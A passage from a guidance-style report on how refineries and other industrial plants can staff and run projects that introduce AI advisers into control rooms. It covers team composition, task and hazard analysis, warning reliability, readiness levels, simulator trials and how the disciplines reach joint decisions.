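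| Human factors specialist | Attention, workload, error and learning | Can a person do this task in the time available? Which skills will fade? | Operators get a monitoring task that people can't do reliably |
| Data scientist | Training data, accuracy and weak spots | In which conditions has the model seen too little data? | Operators rely on the model in conditions it never learned |
| Machine-learning engineer | Installation, updates and monitoring of the model | Which version is running? How can the plant go back to the last one? | An update changes the advice and the crew doesn't know |
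| Data owner | Where data come from and who may use them | Are the labels right? May the supplier train on these data? | Nobody corrects bad data or controls their use |
| Cybersecurity specialist | Attack routes and protective measures | Who could alter the data or the model? Which connections are necessary? | A new connection opens a route into the control system |
| Safety engineer | Hazards and the barriers against them | What protects the plant if the AI and the operator both fail? | The team plans for normal operation and overlooks major accidents |
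| Trainer and procedure writer | How crews learn and which instructions they follow | What must operators practise without the AI? | The crew meets its first AI failure on the live plant |
| Safety delegate | Workers' concerns about health and safety | How will staffing, workload and the monitoring of workers change? | Objections emerge after the company has committed itself |
| Supplier | The product's design, tests and known limits | What changed in the last update? Which features can the plant switch off? | The plant depends on a product whose limits it doesn't know |

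### Operators, human factors specialists and safety delegates

When a project is short of time, one operator, human factors specialist or safety delegate may speak for "the human side" alone. Suppose managers at a gas plant plan to have AI control acid gas removal and to cut the night console crew from two operators to one.

The team needs both an operator and a human factors specialist. The operator knows what the second person on a shift does. When a compressor trips, for example, one person may watch the process while the other answers the phone and the radio. But an operator may expect to stay alert through a quiet night alone, although research on attention suggests otherwise. The human factors specialist knows that research and can measure workload in a simulator trial. The Energy Institute's *Human factors engineering in projects* (2020), guidance for the energy industry, treats specialist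 input as essential for any workload assessment. However, the specialist hasn't run the plant and might not think to include the phone in the trial.

Unlike either of them, the safety delegate has a mandate from the workforce and can raise how the staffing cut affects everyone's health and safety, including people who never meet the design team. The delegate may come from another department and know little about that console or about human attention. If an operator on the team is also a delegate, the company should still treat the two roles separately, because approving a display as a user doesn't mean accepting a smaller crew on behalf of colleagues.

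Operators can do more than answer a specialist's questions. In a case study, *Operator collaboration in control room design*, Andrew (2010) argues that operators can be better than many line managers and human factors specialists at investigating work in its setting, writing instructions, setting priorities and evaluating performance. This is a good reason to give operators real design work, but it doesn't show that they know how fatigue or long periods of monitoring affect people in general.

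Workers' interests can also differ from the project's goals. At the workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, described a call centre that automated its easy calls. Employees lost the breaks those calls had provided and became more stressed and anxious from handling only difficult ones. An employee asked to test the software could have correctly reported that it handled easy calls well, but a workers' representative would have had reason to ask how automating them would affect the employees' remaining work.

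Tara Behrend of Michigan State University gave another example, in which surgical students performed unnaturally because they feared an AI training system would record their mistakes. Operators might similarly hesitate to override an AI system if they expect managers to use the record against them. A safety delegate can press for an agreement on who sees that record and why. Such agreements are harder to reach when projects leave delegates out, as Havtil found offshore.

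### The core team and the small firm

Fourteen people are too many to discuss every screen, so the team needs a smaller core. A reasonable core would be the project leader, an operator, a process or control engineer, the human factors specialist and a data scientist, because almost every decision about oversight depends on what the plant, the model and the person can do. This selection is a judgement, not a rule from either older model. The NRC doesn't prescribe an organisational structure, and says the team's membership may change as responsibility passes from a supplier to the operating company.

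The others can join when the work reaches their subject. ISO recommends planning participation in detail at the beginning, and the plan can link each expert to a particular decision. Cybersecurity staff should join before anyone chooses how data will leave the control network, and maintenance technicians should join when the team selects measurements for the model. The safety delegate needn't attend every meeting but should see the plans from the start, and certainly before managers decide on staffing. For very large projects, the Energy Institute suggests a human factors working group with permanent representatives of the relevant disciplines and users.

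The same guidance matches the specialist's level to the project. A human factors lead should have professional certification and at least five years' experience in high-hazard industries, including two in energy. A practitioner needs a relevant degree and a year's experience. Where the need is low, a non-specialist engineer who has taken an awareness course may apply the standards.

Projects generally need less specialist input when they make minor changes and introduce no new displays or equipment. Few AI projects meet that condition, because even an AI recommendation in a small window on an existing screen gives the operator something new to judge.

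A small firm can hire an outside specialist and appoint an employee as coordinator. The coordinator, who needs only awareness training, is the first contact for the project and makes sure that colleagues take human factors into account. The NRC also accepts that one person may have several kinds of expertise and that two people can combine their experience to meet a requirement.

Suppose a small water company is buying software to control its pumps. One engineer could cover the process and the control system, a senior operator and a technician could represent the users, and the supplier could provide the data science. A human factors consultant might come for a few days to study the operators' tasks, review the prototype and run the trial.

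The Energy Institute says equipment vendors are unlikely to employ human factors specialists, so the water company shouldn't assume that its supplier has already done this work. For critical or custom-made equipment, the Institute expects the project to provide its own specialist input. The company should also pay for an independent review of the model if nobody on its staff can question the supplier's data scientist. A manager can reasonably lead the project and look after its data, but can't also speak for the workers.

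### Choosing the operators

Experienced operators may recognise bad advice from the AI because they have run the process by hand, but new operators will learn the plant with the AI already in place. Valentine described a study in which increasing automation left fewer people with the experience to know when and how to intervene. If only veterans can oversee a system, oversight will weaken as they retire. The team should therefore find out early whether newer operators can recognise the same bad advice.

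ISO requires the analysis of operators' tasks to cover start-up, shutdown, emergencies and partial shutdown for maintenance as well as normal running, so it makes sense to choose people who have been through these situations. Years of service are an imperfect guide to this experience, because an operator who has restarted the unit after a trip may be more useful than one who has seen only normal running for ten years.

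Crews on different shifts can work with the same system differently, though neither of ISO's two principles on membership mentions shifts. One crew may silence an alert that another relies on, and a night crew may have no engineer nearby to ask about a strange recommendation. Choosing whoever is easiest to release from the day shift would miss these differences. Representatives from at least two crews, with time to consult the others, would capture more of them.

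Having several representatives also protects the project when one is on leave or has unusual preferences. The Energy Institute recommends briefing a number of people who can contribute throughout, for consistency and to win support. After months on a project, however, these representatives know the design too well to show how a colleague seeing it for the first time will react. Simulator trials should therefore include operators who had no part in the design.

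Maintenance crews deserve more attention than ISO 11064-1 might suggest. It classes maintenance engineers as "secondary users" of a control centre, along with cleaners and visitors. The Energy Institute and ISO 9241-210 both count maintainers as users in their own right. This suits AI better because a technician who replaces or recalibrates a sensor changes the data the model receives.

When a plant doesn't exist yet, the team can start with experienced operators from a similar plant and study how they work. Edmonds describes a gas liquefaction plant on a new site in Canada where end users took part in the early analyses and reviewed the concept. The company can add future operators to the team as it hires them, and has good reason to hire a few early.

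ISO acknowledges that an innovative project may find few comparable workplaces to study. Operators from an older plant can explain how a compressor trip develops, but if they have never worked with AI, they can only guess how they would respond to its advice. The team can rely on their knowledge of the process, but should use a simulator to test how the people who will run the AI-enabled plant respond to the AI.

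## What does the team do between the first idea and start-up?

Suppose a refinery wants an AI adviser to warn its control-room operators of coming alarms. On one unit, a dip in steam pressure can trip a compressor and stop production. The adviser would learn from years of recorded pressures, flows and alarms, then display a warning with a likely cause. An operator would decide what to do. The refinery and all its figures are imaginary, but similar products are on sale, including the Honeywell assistant that TotalEnergies tried at Port Arthur.

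The table shows one way to divide the work. The last column lists findings that should stop the project, at least until the team has dealt with them.

| Step | Who leads | What goes in | What comes out | What can stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Project leader | The operators' problem and the possible remedies | A written purpose, limits of use and measures of success | A simple repair would solve the problem |
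| Review of operating experience | Operator, with the human factors specialist | Alarm logs, incident reports, interviews, other sites' results | Problems to fix and features to keep | The records contain too few real events |
| Task analysis | Human factors specialist | Observation of the work, response times of the process | Steps, information needs, time required and time available | Operators can't finish in time |
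| Function allocation | Process engineer | The task analysis, the limits of people and software | A decision on who or what does each part | Neither people nor software can do a necessary part reliably |
| Hazard analysis | Safety engineer | The tasks and the ways the adviser can fail | Dangerous scenarios and safeguards | A failure could cause a major accident and nothing independent prevents it |
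| Interface and procedure design | Human factors specialist, with the control engineer | Information needs and safeguards | A working prototype and draft procedures | Operators can't tell a plausible warning from a bad one |
| Simulator trials | A test leader from outside the design team | The prototype, scenarios and pass criteria | A pass or fail, and a list of faults | Crews fail a criterion |
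| Training | Trainer | Procedures and trial results | Crews who can work with and without the adviser | Crews can't manage when the adviser is off |
| Start-up | Operations manager | Trained crews and the tested version | An adviser in daily use | Live results are worse than those in the trials |

The order can vary. The NRC puts function allocation before task analysis, because a new plant has no tasks until its designers decide what people will do there. At the refinery, operators already deal with steam dips, so the team can study that work before deciding how much of it to give to software. The team will have to return to both steps later, since the adviser will change the work.

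### Scoping and operating experience

The project leader starts by asking the operators what goes wrong now. If the dips come from a worn valve in the boiler house, a repair would help more than a warning. Johnsen and Park recommend the hierarchy of controls, a safety principle that ranks removing a hazard above substituting something safer, with alarms and displays below both, and procedures and training lower still. The adviser is a kind of alarm, so the team should look for a better remedy first.

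The existing alarms also matter, because another source of warnings could make things worse on a console that already sounds too many. Johnsen and Park report that when Norway's offshore regulator audited alarm systems in 2021 and 2022, only one installation received no remarks.

If the project still seems worthwhile, the leader writes a short scope that limits the adviser to predicting low steam pressure on one unit during normal running. The adviser will be off during start-up and shutdown. The project will succeed if it reduces compressor trips without adding to the console operator's work.

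An operator and the human factors specialist then review what has happened on this unit and on similar ones. The NRC expects such a review to include interviews about failures and upsets as well as normal running, and to identify good features that the new design should keep. If a technology is new to a plant, the NRC expects designers to look at sites that already use it. The reviewers should also look at the notes and memory aids that operators have stuck to their consoles, because these often show what the present design lacks. Operators may also use equipment in ways its designers never intended. At the refinery, for example, they might treat a minor steam alarm as their cue to phone the boiler house, and might stop calling if the adviser replaced that alarm.

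Little has been published about experience with AI advisers. Honeywell (2025) reported that its assistant had forecast five potential events at Port Arthur, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. Honeywell later reported an average of 5 to 10 minutes across all its pilot projects, including one at Chevron. Neither announcement gives the number of false warnings or the number of alarms that came without a warning, so the five forecasts don't show how reliable the assistant is. The refinery should ask its supplier for both numbers, and for the shortest warning time as well as the average.

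The team should also ask when the supplier collected the figures. Herrmann (2026) points out in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that AI systems that predict failures in industrial maintenance often give many false alarms when they are new. The team may be able to decide sooner from the refinery's own records whether to continue. If the unit has had only six steam dips in ten years, the data scientist has too little data to train or test a model, and the project should probably end here.

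### Task analysis and the time budget

For the task analysis, the human factors specialist asks operators to talk through the last steam dip at the console. The operator notices the falling pressure, looks for the cause and decides which equipment can do without steam. The operator then phones the people who run that equipment, closes valves and checks that the pressure is recovering. The specialist records what the operator needs to know at each step, how long it takes and what else is happening. The NRC also wants the analysis to cover work that automation creates, such as monitoring it, noticing that it has failed and carrying on without it.

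A safety-critical task analysis examines in more depth the tasks in which a mistake could contribute to a major accident. The specialist asks how someone might get each step wrong, what would make the mistake more likely and how anyone would discover it. For example, an operator in a hurry might cut the steam to a turbine that drives a cooling-water pump. Johnsen and Park recommend using the results to design displays, write procedures and assign responsibilities. They also note that ISO's two standards on human-centred design seldom name practical techniques like this one, so a team that follows only the standards may not know how to carry out the analysis.

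The task analysis also shows whether the operator has enough time to complete the task. The NRC's method compares the time available, based on an analysis of how the plant behaves, with the time the steps take, including thinking, plus a margin. The steps may use only displays and controls that would still work in that situation.

Suppose the refinery's existing alarm sounds 4 minutes before the compressor trips, and the pressure takes 3 minutes to recover after the operator closes the valves. The operator then has 1 minute to act, plus however long the warning comes before the alarm.

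| Warning before the alarm | Time for the operator to notice, understand and act |
|---|---|
| None | 1 minute |
| 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 11 minutes |

Without the adviser, the operator has little chance of preventing the trip. A warning like Honeywell's would give the operator 6 to 11 minutes to prevent it. Johnsen and Park observe that noticing, understanding and acting correctly in a crisis can take 10 minutes. The operator would have 10 minutes only if the warning came at least 9 minutes before the alarm, and even then there would be no margin.

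Averages make the situation look better than it is. If half of the warnings came 13 minutes before the alarm and half came 3 minutes before it, the average would be 8 minutes, but in half of the cases the operator would have only 4 minutes to act.

The ten-minute figure is rough. Johnsen and Park derive it largely from the guideline of six high-priority alarms an hour, which concerns workload, not response time. They also cite the pilots who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled both engines. Those pilots took about 2 minutes to decide, with long experience and an excellent cockpit, and Johnsen and Park treat this as an exceptional minimum. They advise assessing the time for each unexpected situation, which is typically between 2 and 10 minutes. Ten minutes is therefore a cautious planning figure, and the team should replace it with times from its own simulator.

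Even so, the refinery can use the calculation to set limits on what it asks of its operators. With 6 minutes, an operator can probably carry out a response the crew has prepared and practised, but nobody should rely on that operator to diagnose an unfamiliar problem or to be the compressor's only protection.

### Function allocation

The process engineer leads the function allocation because so much depends on how fast the process moves. The NRC describes five levels of automation. For cutting steam, they would mean the following:

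- Manual control: the operator watches the pressure, chooses what to cut and closes the valves.
- Shared operation: the adviser predicts the dip and the operator does the rest.
- Operation by consent: software proposes the cuts and makes them once the operator agrees.
- Operation by exception: software makes the cuts itself, except in situations that the team has reserved for a person.
- Fully automatic control: software always makes the cuts.

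The NRC's reasons for automating a function include a very short response time, frequent repetition and a need for great precision. People should keep functions that call for knowledge and judgement, or that keep them involved enough to take over when necessary. Here these criteria conflict, because six minutes is short, but choosing what to cut takes judgement about what the neighbouring units are doing that day.

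One solution is to make most of the decision in advance. At the start of each shift, the operator approves a list of equipment that can lose steam. When a warning comes, the operator checks that it is plausible and confirms the list, and software then closes the valves, an arrangement called operation by consent. The compressor keeps its automatic trip, so a missed warning may reduce production but shouldn't wreck it. If crews in the simulator take too long even to confirm the list, the team can let the software make the first small cuts on its own, or give up the idea.

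The engineer also has to add up everything the console operator does, and the NRC counts monitoring the automation as part of that job.

Suppliers are already moving towards more automation. Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition in June, after a live proof of concept at Borouge International's Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi. The system includes the assistant but can also make automated decisions. Honeywell expects it to widen operators' responsibilities and to let less experienced operators run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's.

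Software that acts by itself can respond in time, but operators still have to catch its mistakes, and they would be looking after more equipment with less experience. Honeywell gives no figures on how often operators catch a wrong decision. If the refinery later wants to upgrade from advice to automatic action, the team should repeat the task analysis because the operator's job will change.

### Hazard analysis

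The safety engineer next leads a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A group goes through the work step by step and uses guide words, such as "no" or "late", to think of ways it could go wrong. For the adviser's warnings, part of the result might look like this:

| Guide word | What could happen | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No | A frozen sensor hides the dip, so no warning appears | An alarm that uses a different sensor |
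| Late | The warning comes 1 minute before the alarm | The approved list and the automatic trip |
| More | Twenty warnings appear while the unit is starting up | The adviser switches off during start-up and clearly shows that it is off |
| Other than | The adviser names the wrong cause | The display shows the readings behind the suggested cause |

A HAZOP can be quick. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) describes one for an AI system that advises air traffic controllers on the order in which aircraft should use a runway. Seven people completed it in a day, using a task analysis that had taken four people two days. The HAZOP produced recommendations for the controllers' training and for the display.

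Accidents usually need more than one thing to go wrong, so the team should also combine problems into scenarios. In an example from Stroeve and colleagues, something near the runway distracts the controller just as the system moves a departing aircraft ahead of an arriving one. The controller misses the change, is briefly confused and then clears the departure late, because the screen now shows it first. The arriving aircraft has to break off its landing. At the refinery, a warning might appear during shift handover, when each operator assumes the other has dealt with it.

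To decide which scenarios deserve most attention, the team can estimate how likely people are to make a mistake in each. *Implications of Human Reliability Analysis for Human Readiness Levels* (Boring, 2022) illustrates this with a method from the nuclear industry. The method starts from an error rate of 1 in 1,000 for a well-designed system. It multiplies that rate by 5 for a highly complex task and by 50 for a missing or misleading display, which together raise the estimate to 1 in 4. Boring stresses that such figures are very uncertain, so they are more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting how often a crew will fail. Here they suggest that a wrong cause on the screen deserves at least as much attention as a missing warning.

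### Interface and procedure design

The human factors specialist and the control engineer now turn these findings into a prototype. Its main screen needs to show when the alarm is likely, what the probable cause is, which readings support that cause and which equipment is on the approved list. The operator should be able to read this at a glance, with more detail available when there is time. The runway system that Stroeve and colleagues studied displays a short reason, such as an aircraft approaching too fast, and controllers can ask for up to six levels of detail.

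The team also has to decide what happens if the operator does nothing. When the runway system proposes a new order, the display blinks for ten seconds and then keeps showing the new order. A controller who missed the change has in effect accepted it. At the refinery, a warning could instead stay visible until someone accepts or rejects it, and software should never close a valve just because no one objected.

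Operators need ways to correct the adviser without switching it off. Herrmann describes several for maintenance alerts. An operator can reject a single alert or temporarily raise the threshold for alerts. Before changing the threshold, the operator can check whether the system would still have caught past failures. The change should expire automatically so that nobody has to remember to reverse it. During a planned boiler test, for instance, a refinery operator might make the adviser less sensitive for two hours, after which it would return to normal.

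The procedures should be short enough to use in six minutes. They should cover how to check a warning, whom to call and how to work when the adviser is off. They should also state that existing alarms still require a response, whether or not the adviser gave a warning.

### How many warnings would be true?

Before the team settles the design, the data scientist tests the model on 1,000 ten-minute periods, or about a week of operation. Ten of them contain a real event. The model detects 90% of the real events and gives a false warning in 5% of the other 990 periods. It therefore gives 9 true warnings and about 50 false ones, and misses 1 event, so only about 15% of its warnings are true.

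Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because real events are rare. The model is right in about 95% of all periods, which might satisfy the data scientist at first, but a model that never gave a warning would be right in 99%. A data scientist who recognises this would probably raise the threshold for a warning.

An operator would see about four warnings in a 12-hour shift, and usually at most one would be true. That is far fewer than six an hour, so the workload seems manageable, but most of the warnings would be false. The operator might also recognise a pattern that isn't in the data, perhaps that half of the false warnings came while the boiler house was switching boilers. Switching is planned work, but the model has no data on it, so the remedy would be to add that data.

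The human factors specialist would expect crews to stop checking warnings that are usually false. The missed event is also a concern if operators have come to rely on the adviser. The specialist would probably replace the alarm sound with a quieter signal and put everything needed for a check on one screen. Checking the 50 false warnings would take more than eight hours a week at 10 minutes each, but only about 17 minutes at 20 seconds each, in which case 15% may be acceptable.

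The table compares the original design with the two changes to the model.

| Design | True warnings | False warnings | Missed events | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | About 50 | 1 | About 15% |
| Higher threshold (80% detection, 1% false-alarm rate) | 8 | About 10 | 2 | About 45% |
| Model knows about boiler switching | 9 | About 25 | 1 | About 27% |

A higher threshold triples the share of warnings that are true but doubles the number of missed events. It may also delay warnings, because the model needs clearer signs before issuing one, and the time budget has few spare minutes. Information about boiler switching has neither disadvantage, so the team should try that first.

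The share of true warnings also depends on how often real events occur. On a unit with only one event in the 1,000 periods, the original model would still give about 50 false warnings, and fewer than 2% of its warnings would be true. A supplier's results from a unit with frequent events are therefore a poor guide to how credible the warnings will be on other units, even if the model works equally well there.

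### Human and technology readiness levels

A full simulator trial is expensive, so the team should first check that both the technology and its design for users are ready. Many industries rate technology on NASA's nine-level scale of technology readiness. In 2021 the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published a matching scale of human readiness levels as the standard ANSI/HFES 400. A human readiness level rates how ready a technology is for its users, not the users themselves.

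| Level | Technology readiness | Human readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers know the basic principles | Researchers know the relevant human abilities and behaviour |
| 2 | The team has a concept | The team has human-centred concepts and guidelines |
| 3 | Experiments support the key function | The team has requirements for human performance |
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | The team has modelled the options and tested parts of the task |
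| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | Evaluations of prototypes in realistic part-task simulations have informed the design |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | The mature design works in a high-fidelity simulator or the real setting |
| 7 | A prototype works in the operational environment | Representative users have tested the design there, with the system's hardware and software |
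| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests | The finished design has passed tests with representative users in actual operations |
| 9 | The system has proved itself in use | The system works in use, and the company systematically monitors people and technology together |

The US Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering says the two ratings should rise together. Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards* explains that at level 4, engineers test components in a laboratory while human factors specialists do comparable work on design options and parts of the users' task.

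Suppose the refinery's model has predicted well on live data for three months, with its warnings hidden from the operators. Its technology readiness might be at level 7. If operators have only tried parts of the task on a rough prototype, human readiness is at level 4. A manager who saw only the technology rating might approve start-up, although nobody has yet watched a crew respond to a warning.

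Boring gives a similar example of a new nuclear reactor whose hardware matures before anyone has worked out how people will operate it. The regulator can't license the reactor until operators have shown they can run it, so the project may face long delays. In Boring's opposite example, developers demonstrate an advanced control room while much of its automation is still simulated. Boring considers this less risky because the design remains a prototype until the technology catches up. Simulated automation can still mislead a team, however. If a colleague behind the scenes triggers every warning correctly, operators may like the adviser, but their reaction won't show how they would treat one whose warnings are mostly false.

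*Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) adapts the human readiness scale to machine learning by giving each level a technical and a human condition. Its example is a model that helps staff prioritise maintenance jobs. To complete level 1, the team must identify the records the model needs and study the tasks and roles of the staff who will use it. To complete level 4, the model must reach its performance targets and staff must have tried parts of the task with a prototype. The example shows how to apply the scale but provides no evidence that using the scale improves projects.

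A rating also applies only to the version the team tested, so if the data scientist retrains the adviser, the team should check whether the rating still holds.

### What a simulator trial measures

In a simulator trial, crews use the adviser, the rest of the control room and the new procedures together. The NRC expects such a trial when a modification changes operators' tasks, makes them more demanding or could otherwise degrade performance. A minor change may not need a trial, but the adviser does because it changes what operators do when steam pressure dips.

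No one on the test team, including its leader, should have had a part in the design. The NRC also excludes participants who belong to the design organisation, took part in earlier evaluations or work in a crew that managers chose for its good performance. Participants should receive the same training as other operators until their performance is stable, but should not practise the test scenarios. The simulator should closely resemble the real control room, including its noise and data delays.

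The scenarios should include the adviser's failures as well as its successes. Each crew might deal with a true warning, a true warning after several false ones, a dip without any warning and a warning with the wrong cause. Some runs should use the smallest crew the refinery allows on a shift. With so few crews, chance could easily give one of them all the hard scenarios, so the NRC advises balancing the scenarios and their order.

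The team must choose its criteria before the trial. The NRC distinguishes pass/fail measures, which decide whether the design is acceptable, from diagnostic measures, which help to explain the results. A criterion can come from an engineering requirement, a comparison with one or more existing systems, or expert judgement. For the adviser, the criteria might be these:

| What the trial measures | Criterion | Basis | Use |
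|---|---|---|---|
| Plant performance | No compressor trip when the warning comes at least 5 minutes before the alarm | Requirement | Pass/fail |
| Time to close the valves after a 5-minute warning | No more than 6 minutes in any run | Requirement, from the time budget | Pass/fail |
| Response to a dip without a warning | No slower than without the adviser | Comparison with the present control room | Pass/fail |
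| Response to a wrong cause | Every crew notices before cutting the wrong equipment | Expert judgement | Pass/fail |
| Situation awareness | At least 80% correct answers about the pressure and its likely course when the tester pauses the simulator | Expert judgement | Diagnostic |
| Workload | Operators' ratings no higher than today | Comparison with the present control room | Diagnostic |

The people running the trial can influence it without meaning to. A tester who knows that a warning is false may glance at the operator, and operators may try harder because someone is watching. The NRC recommends standard instructions, trained testers and a rehearsal with people who won't take part in the real trial.

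Even a careful trial can't prove that rare errors won't happen. Boring points out that an error with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is unlikely to appear without a very large number of runs. If six crews each complete four scenarios without a failure, those 24 successes are still statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. A trial is much better at revealing serious weaknesses than at showing that a design is safe, so the compressor needs its automatic trip even if every crew passes.

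### From trial results to a decision

Passing the trial doesn't settle whether the refinery should go ahead. The framework of Stroeve and colleagues, developed for aviation but intended for other industries too, puts the trial's results beside other concerns. It covers ten areas: safety, resilience, security, human factors, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, and societal and environmental sustainability. The assessors first establish the level of automation, both readiness levels, the relevant areas and any certification objectives. They then follow a cycle of seven steps, which would look like this at the refinery:

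1. Set the objectives, scope and criteria, for example that operators must respond at least as well as they do today.
2. Describe the whole system, including the operators' duties and the other equipment on the console.
3. List the conditions that vary, from normal sensor errors to a distracted operator.
4. Combine these conditions into critical scenarios.
5. Assess each area, using methods such as task analysis, HAZOP and simulation.
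6. Rate each area as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, and consider the ratings together.
7. If the ratings are too uncertain, collect better evidence and assess the areas again.

The design may advance to the next readiness level if every area is rated acceptable, or tolerable with a reasonable trade-off. It needs changes if any area is unacceptable or if too many are only tolerable. When the assessors are unsure, they can give an area more than one rating, so that a lack of evidence isn't mistaken for a pass.

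Stroeve and colleagues tried the framework on the runway system, a prototype that developers had built for Alicante Airport in Spain. Controllers tested it in eight sessions in a realistic tower simulator. They found it useful as an extra safety net and liked its clear explanations, but some came too late. The part that predicts landing times was trained on about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic, so it might perform poorly in unusual conditions at a real airport. A controller who followed bad advice might also be liable for the result.

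The system had completed level 5 on both scales, but the assessors concluded that it had not yet reached level 6 and was not ready for testing in an operational environment. They recommended training on real data, showing how certain the advice is, and clearly dividing responsibility among developers, maintenance engineers, controllers and managers. They also suggested another simulation with deliberately wrong advice, to see whether controllers would notice. The system's developers and managers accepted all the recommended design changes.

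The simulation was by far the largest job, taking 90 days with eight people. Checking the design against 95 human factors requirements took six people one day. It therefore makes sense for a small company to do the quicker analyses first and fix the problems they reveal before running the simulation.

Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared their framework with other approaches or shown that it leads to better systems. They also exclude generative AI and systems that change their own behaviour in service. The refinery's adviser would fit the framework if its model changed only through planned updates. Honeywell's assistant uses language models to analyse plant data, so a team assessing it would need additional methods.

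The framework's main advantage is that it reveals conflicts between areas. Controllers found the runway system too cautious and unable to adapt to their individual styles. Personalised advice might make it more efficient, but it could also reduce safety, complicate teamwork and increase the controllers' liability. If refinery operators similarly asked for individual warning thresholds, this might cause problems that only became apparent when two operators had to share a console.

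### Training and start-up

The trainer uses the trial results to decide what crews must practise. Crews need to know when the adviser is unreliable, and they should experience false warnings, missed events and wrong causes in the simulator before they face them on the plant. For the runway system, Stroeve and colleagues also recommend refresher training and occasional work without the AI's advice, so that controllers keep their skills. At the refinery, every crew should show that it can handle a steam dip with the adviser off. If a crew can't, it needs more training before it uses the adviser.

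The NRC expects training to come before the change and new procedures to be introduced with it. It also warns that the transition can create demands that neither the old nor the new control room would. For example, if the refinery installs the adviser on one console at a time, operators who move between consoles may wait for a warning from a console that doesn't have the adviser yet. Starting with a single unit and crews who stay on it would avoid this.

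Before start-up, the adviser should run for a few weeks on live data with its display hidden from operators. The data scientist can then count true, false and missed warnings and compare the counts with the test results. If the team expected 50 false warnings a week and there are 100, start-up should wait.

The operations manager also needs a rule for when to switch the adviser off, such as after two missed dips in a month, and a way to return to the previous version. The team should agree on that rule before the first live shift, because crews and managers may be reluctant to give up the adviser once they depend on it.

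## How do engineers, human factors specialists and operators reach joint decisions?

Most of the refinery's decisions need knowledge from several people, so the project leader might simply call them all to a meeting. Suppose they return to the idea of raising the adviser's warning threshold. In the data scientist's test, the change had these effects:

| Measure | Original design | Higher threshold |
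|---|---|---|
| Share of all periods in which the model is right | About 95% | About 99% |
| Share of warnings that are true | About 15% | About 45% |
| Real events missed, out of ten | 1 | 2 |

The data scientist reports that the higher threshold makes the adviser more accurate. The operator agrees because far fewer warnings will be false. The safety engineer takes "more accurate" to mean that the adviser will miss fewer events, when it will miss twice as many, so all three could leave the meeting believing they had agreed.

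### Different meanings and different tests

"Safe" also means different things to different people. It can mean that the compressor has an automatic trip, that the operator has time to respond, or that no outsider can alter the data. Definitions of "user" differ too. ISO 9241-210 includes maintenance technicians, whereas *Et menneskesentrert perspektiv på kognitiv teknologi i petroleumsindustrien* (Ernstsen, Aulie and colleagues, 2021) excludes anyone who maintains the system from its definition of an end user. Two managers who both promise to "involve the users" may therefore have different people in mind.

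In a study for Norway's offshore safety regulator, Ernstsen and colleagues interviewed 31 people from 10 companies, including operating companies, drilling companies and suppliers, about machine-learning technology in safety-critical work. The interviewees understood "explainability" in different ways, and the differences did not follow company, industry or profession. A glossary with one meaning for engineers and another for operators would therefore not have helped much. Some of the confusion was about when a model's output can be explained. An expert may be able to explain a complex model's output afterwards, with hours for analysis, even if nobody could explain it during the operation. An engineer and an operator can therefore disagree about whether a model is explainable and both be right, because they have different times in mind.

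Each discipline also judges a tool by its own criteria. In the companies Ernstsen and colleagues studied, developers usually began with technical questions, such as whether good data existed and whether they could reuse the model on other wells. They considered whether end users could understand the model, trust it and fit it into their work only after that, and sometimes they skipped this step. One reason was that users could not always predict how they would work with a tool nobody had used yet. The researchers warn that people may accept whatever they get once development has started.

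The problem also occurs outside oil and gas. *DIP-AI* (2025), which proposes a method for the early stages of AI projects, draws on interviews with project coordinators and on nine research reviews. The coordinators had trouble aligning technical knowledge with knowledge of the work. The reviews revealed gaps in how projects choose their measures and acceptance criteria. If a team hasn't agreed on what counts as failure, its members can each approve the design using different criteria.

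### Collaboration in machine-learning projects

Researchers have studied these difficulties for several years, mostly through interviews. The best-known early study is by Nahar and colleagues, who in 2022 reported on 45 interviews at 28 organisations. According to *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), they found problems of communication, documentation, engineering and process. Data scientists and machine-learning engineers often worked with different assumptions, priorities and terminology. A 2021 study found that data scientists frequently acted as go-betweens for technical and non-technical colleagues, which makes teams rely heavily on one person who may never have worked in a plant.

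Newer studies focus more on industry. *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* looks at collaboration and communication ("CoCo") in the semiconductor industry, where people have to translate between software, hardware and manufacturing. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, describes practical obstacles. Experts in the field where a company will use the AI are expensive and have little time. In one case, staff working on responsible AI were eager for such experts to help evaluate a model, but the timetables didn't match and the budget was too small. Managers were also often reluctant to show unfinished features to outside users.

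Rank also affects whose meaning of a word prevails. Operators generally rank below managers and engineers, and an operator may hesitate to tell a senior engineer that a favourite feature is useless. Operators are also used to receiving finished systems. Wold and Laumann observe in *End User Involvement in the Development of Procedures and Safety Management Systems* that executives usually design the software containing a company's safety procedures, which then passes down to the people who apply them.

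Data scientists can lack influence too, as Valentine's example showed. *When Domains Collide* (2025) describes earlier research in which data scientists had limited access, authority and voice in software teams and had to keep justifying their contribution. On an industrial project, a data scientist who knows that the model was trained on too few compressor trips may therefore be as easy to ignore as an operator who knows what a trip is like at night.

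### Why operators join late

*Cognitive technology development and end-user involvement in the Norwegian petroleum industry* (Sætren, Ernstsen and colleagues, 2023) is a further analysis of the interviews with 31 people from 10 companies. End users hardly took part while developers were designing algorithms and training data, but had a much larger role in offshore testing, implementation, use and improvement.

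The explanations fall into five groups: a focus on technology, a gap between how people understood involvement and what users actually did, poor access to end users, a lack of human factors methods for the early phases, and a lack of official rules. Ernstsen and colleagues' earlier report gives more detail. Some interviewees doubted that end users should take part in early development at all, for these reasons:

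- Developing algorithms is too difficult for them.
- They may misunderstand the task and give developers wrong information.
- No suitable human factors methods exist for this phase.
- End users are scarce, and companies save them for later phases.
- For some future technologies, the end users do not exist yet.

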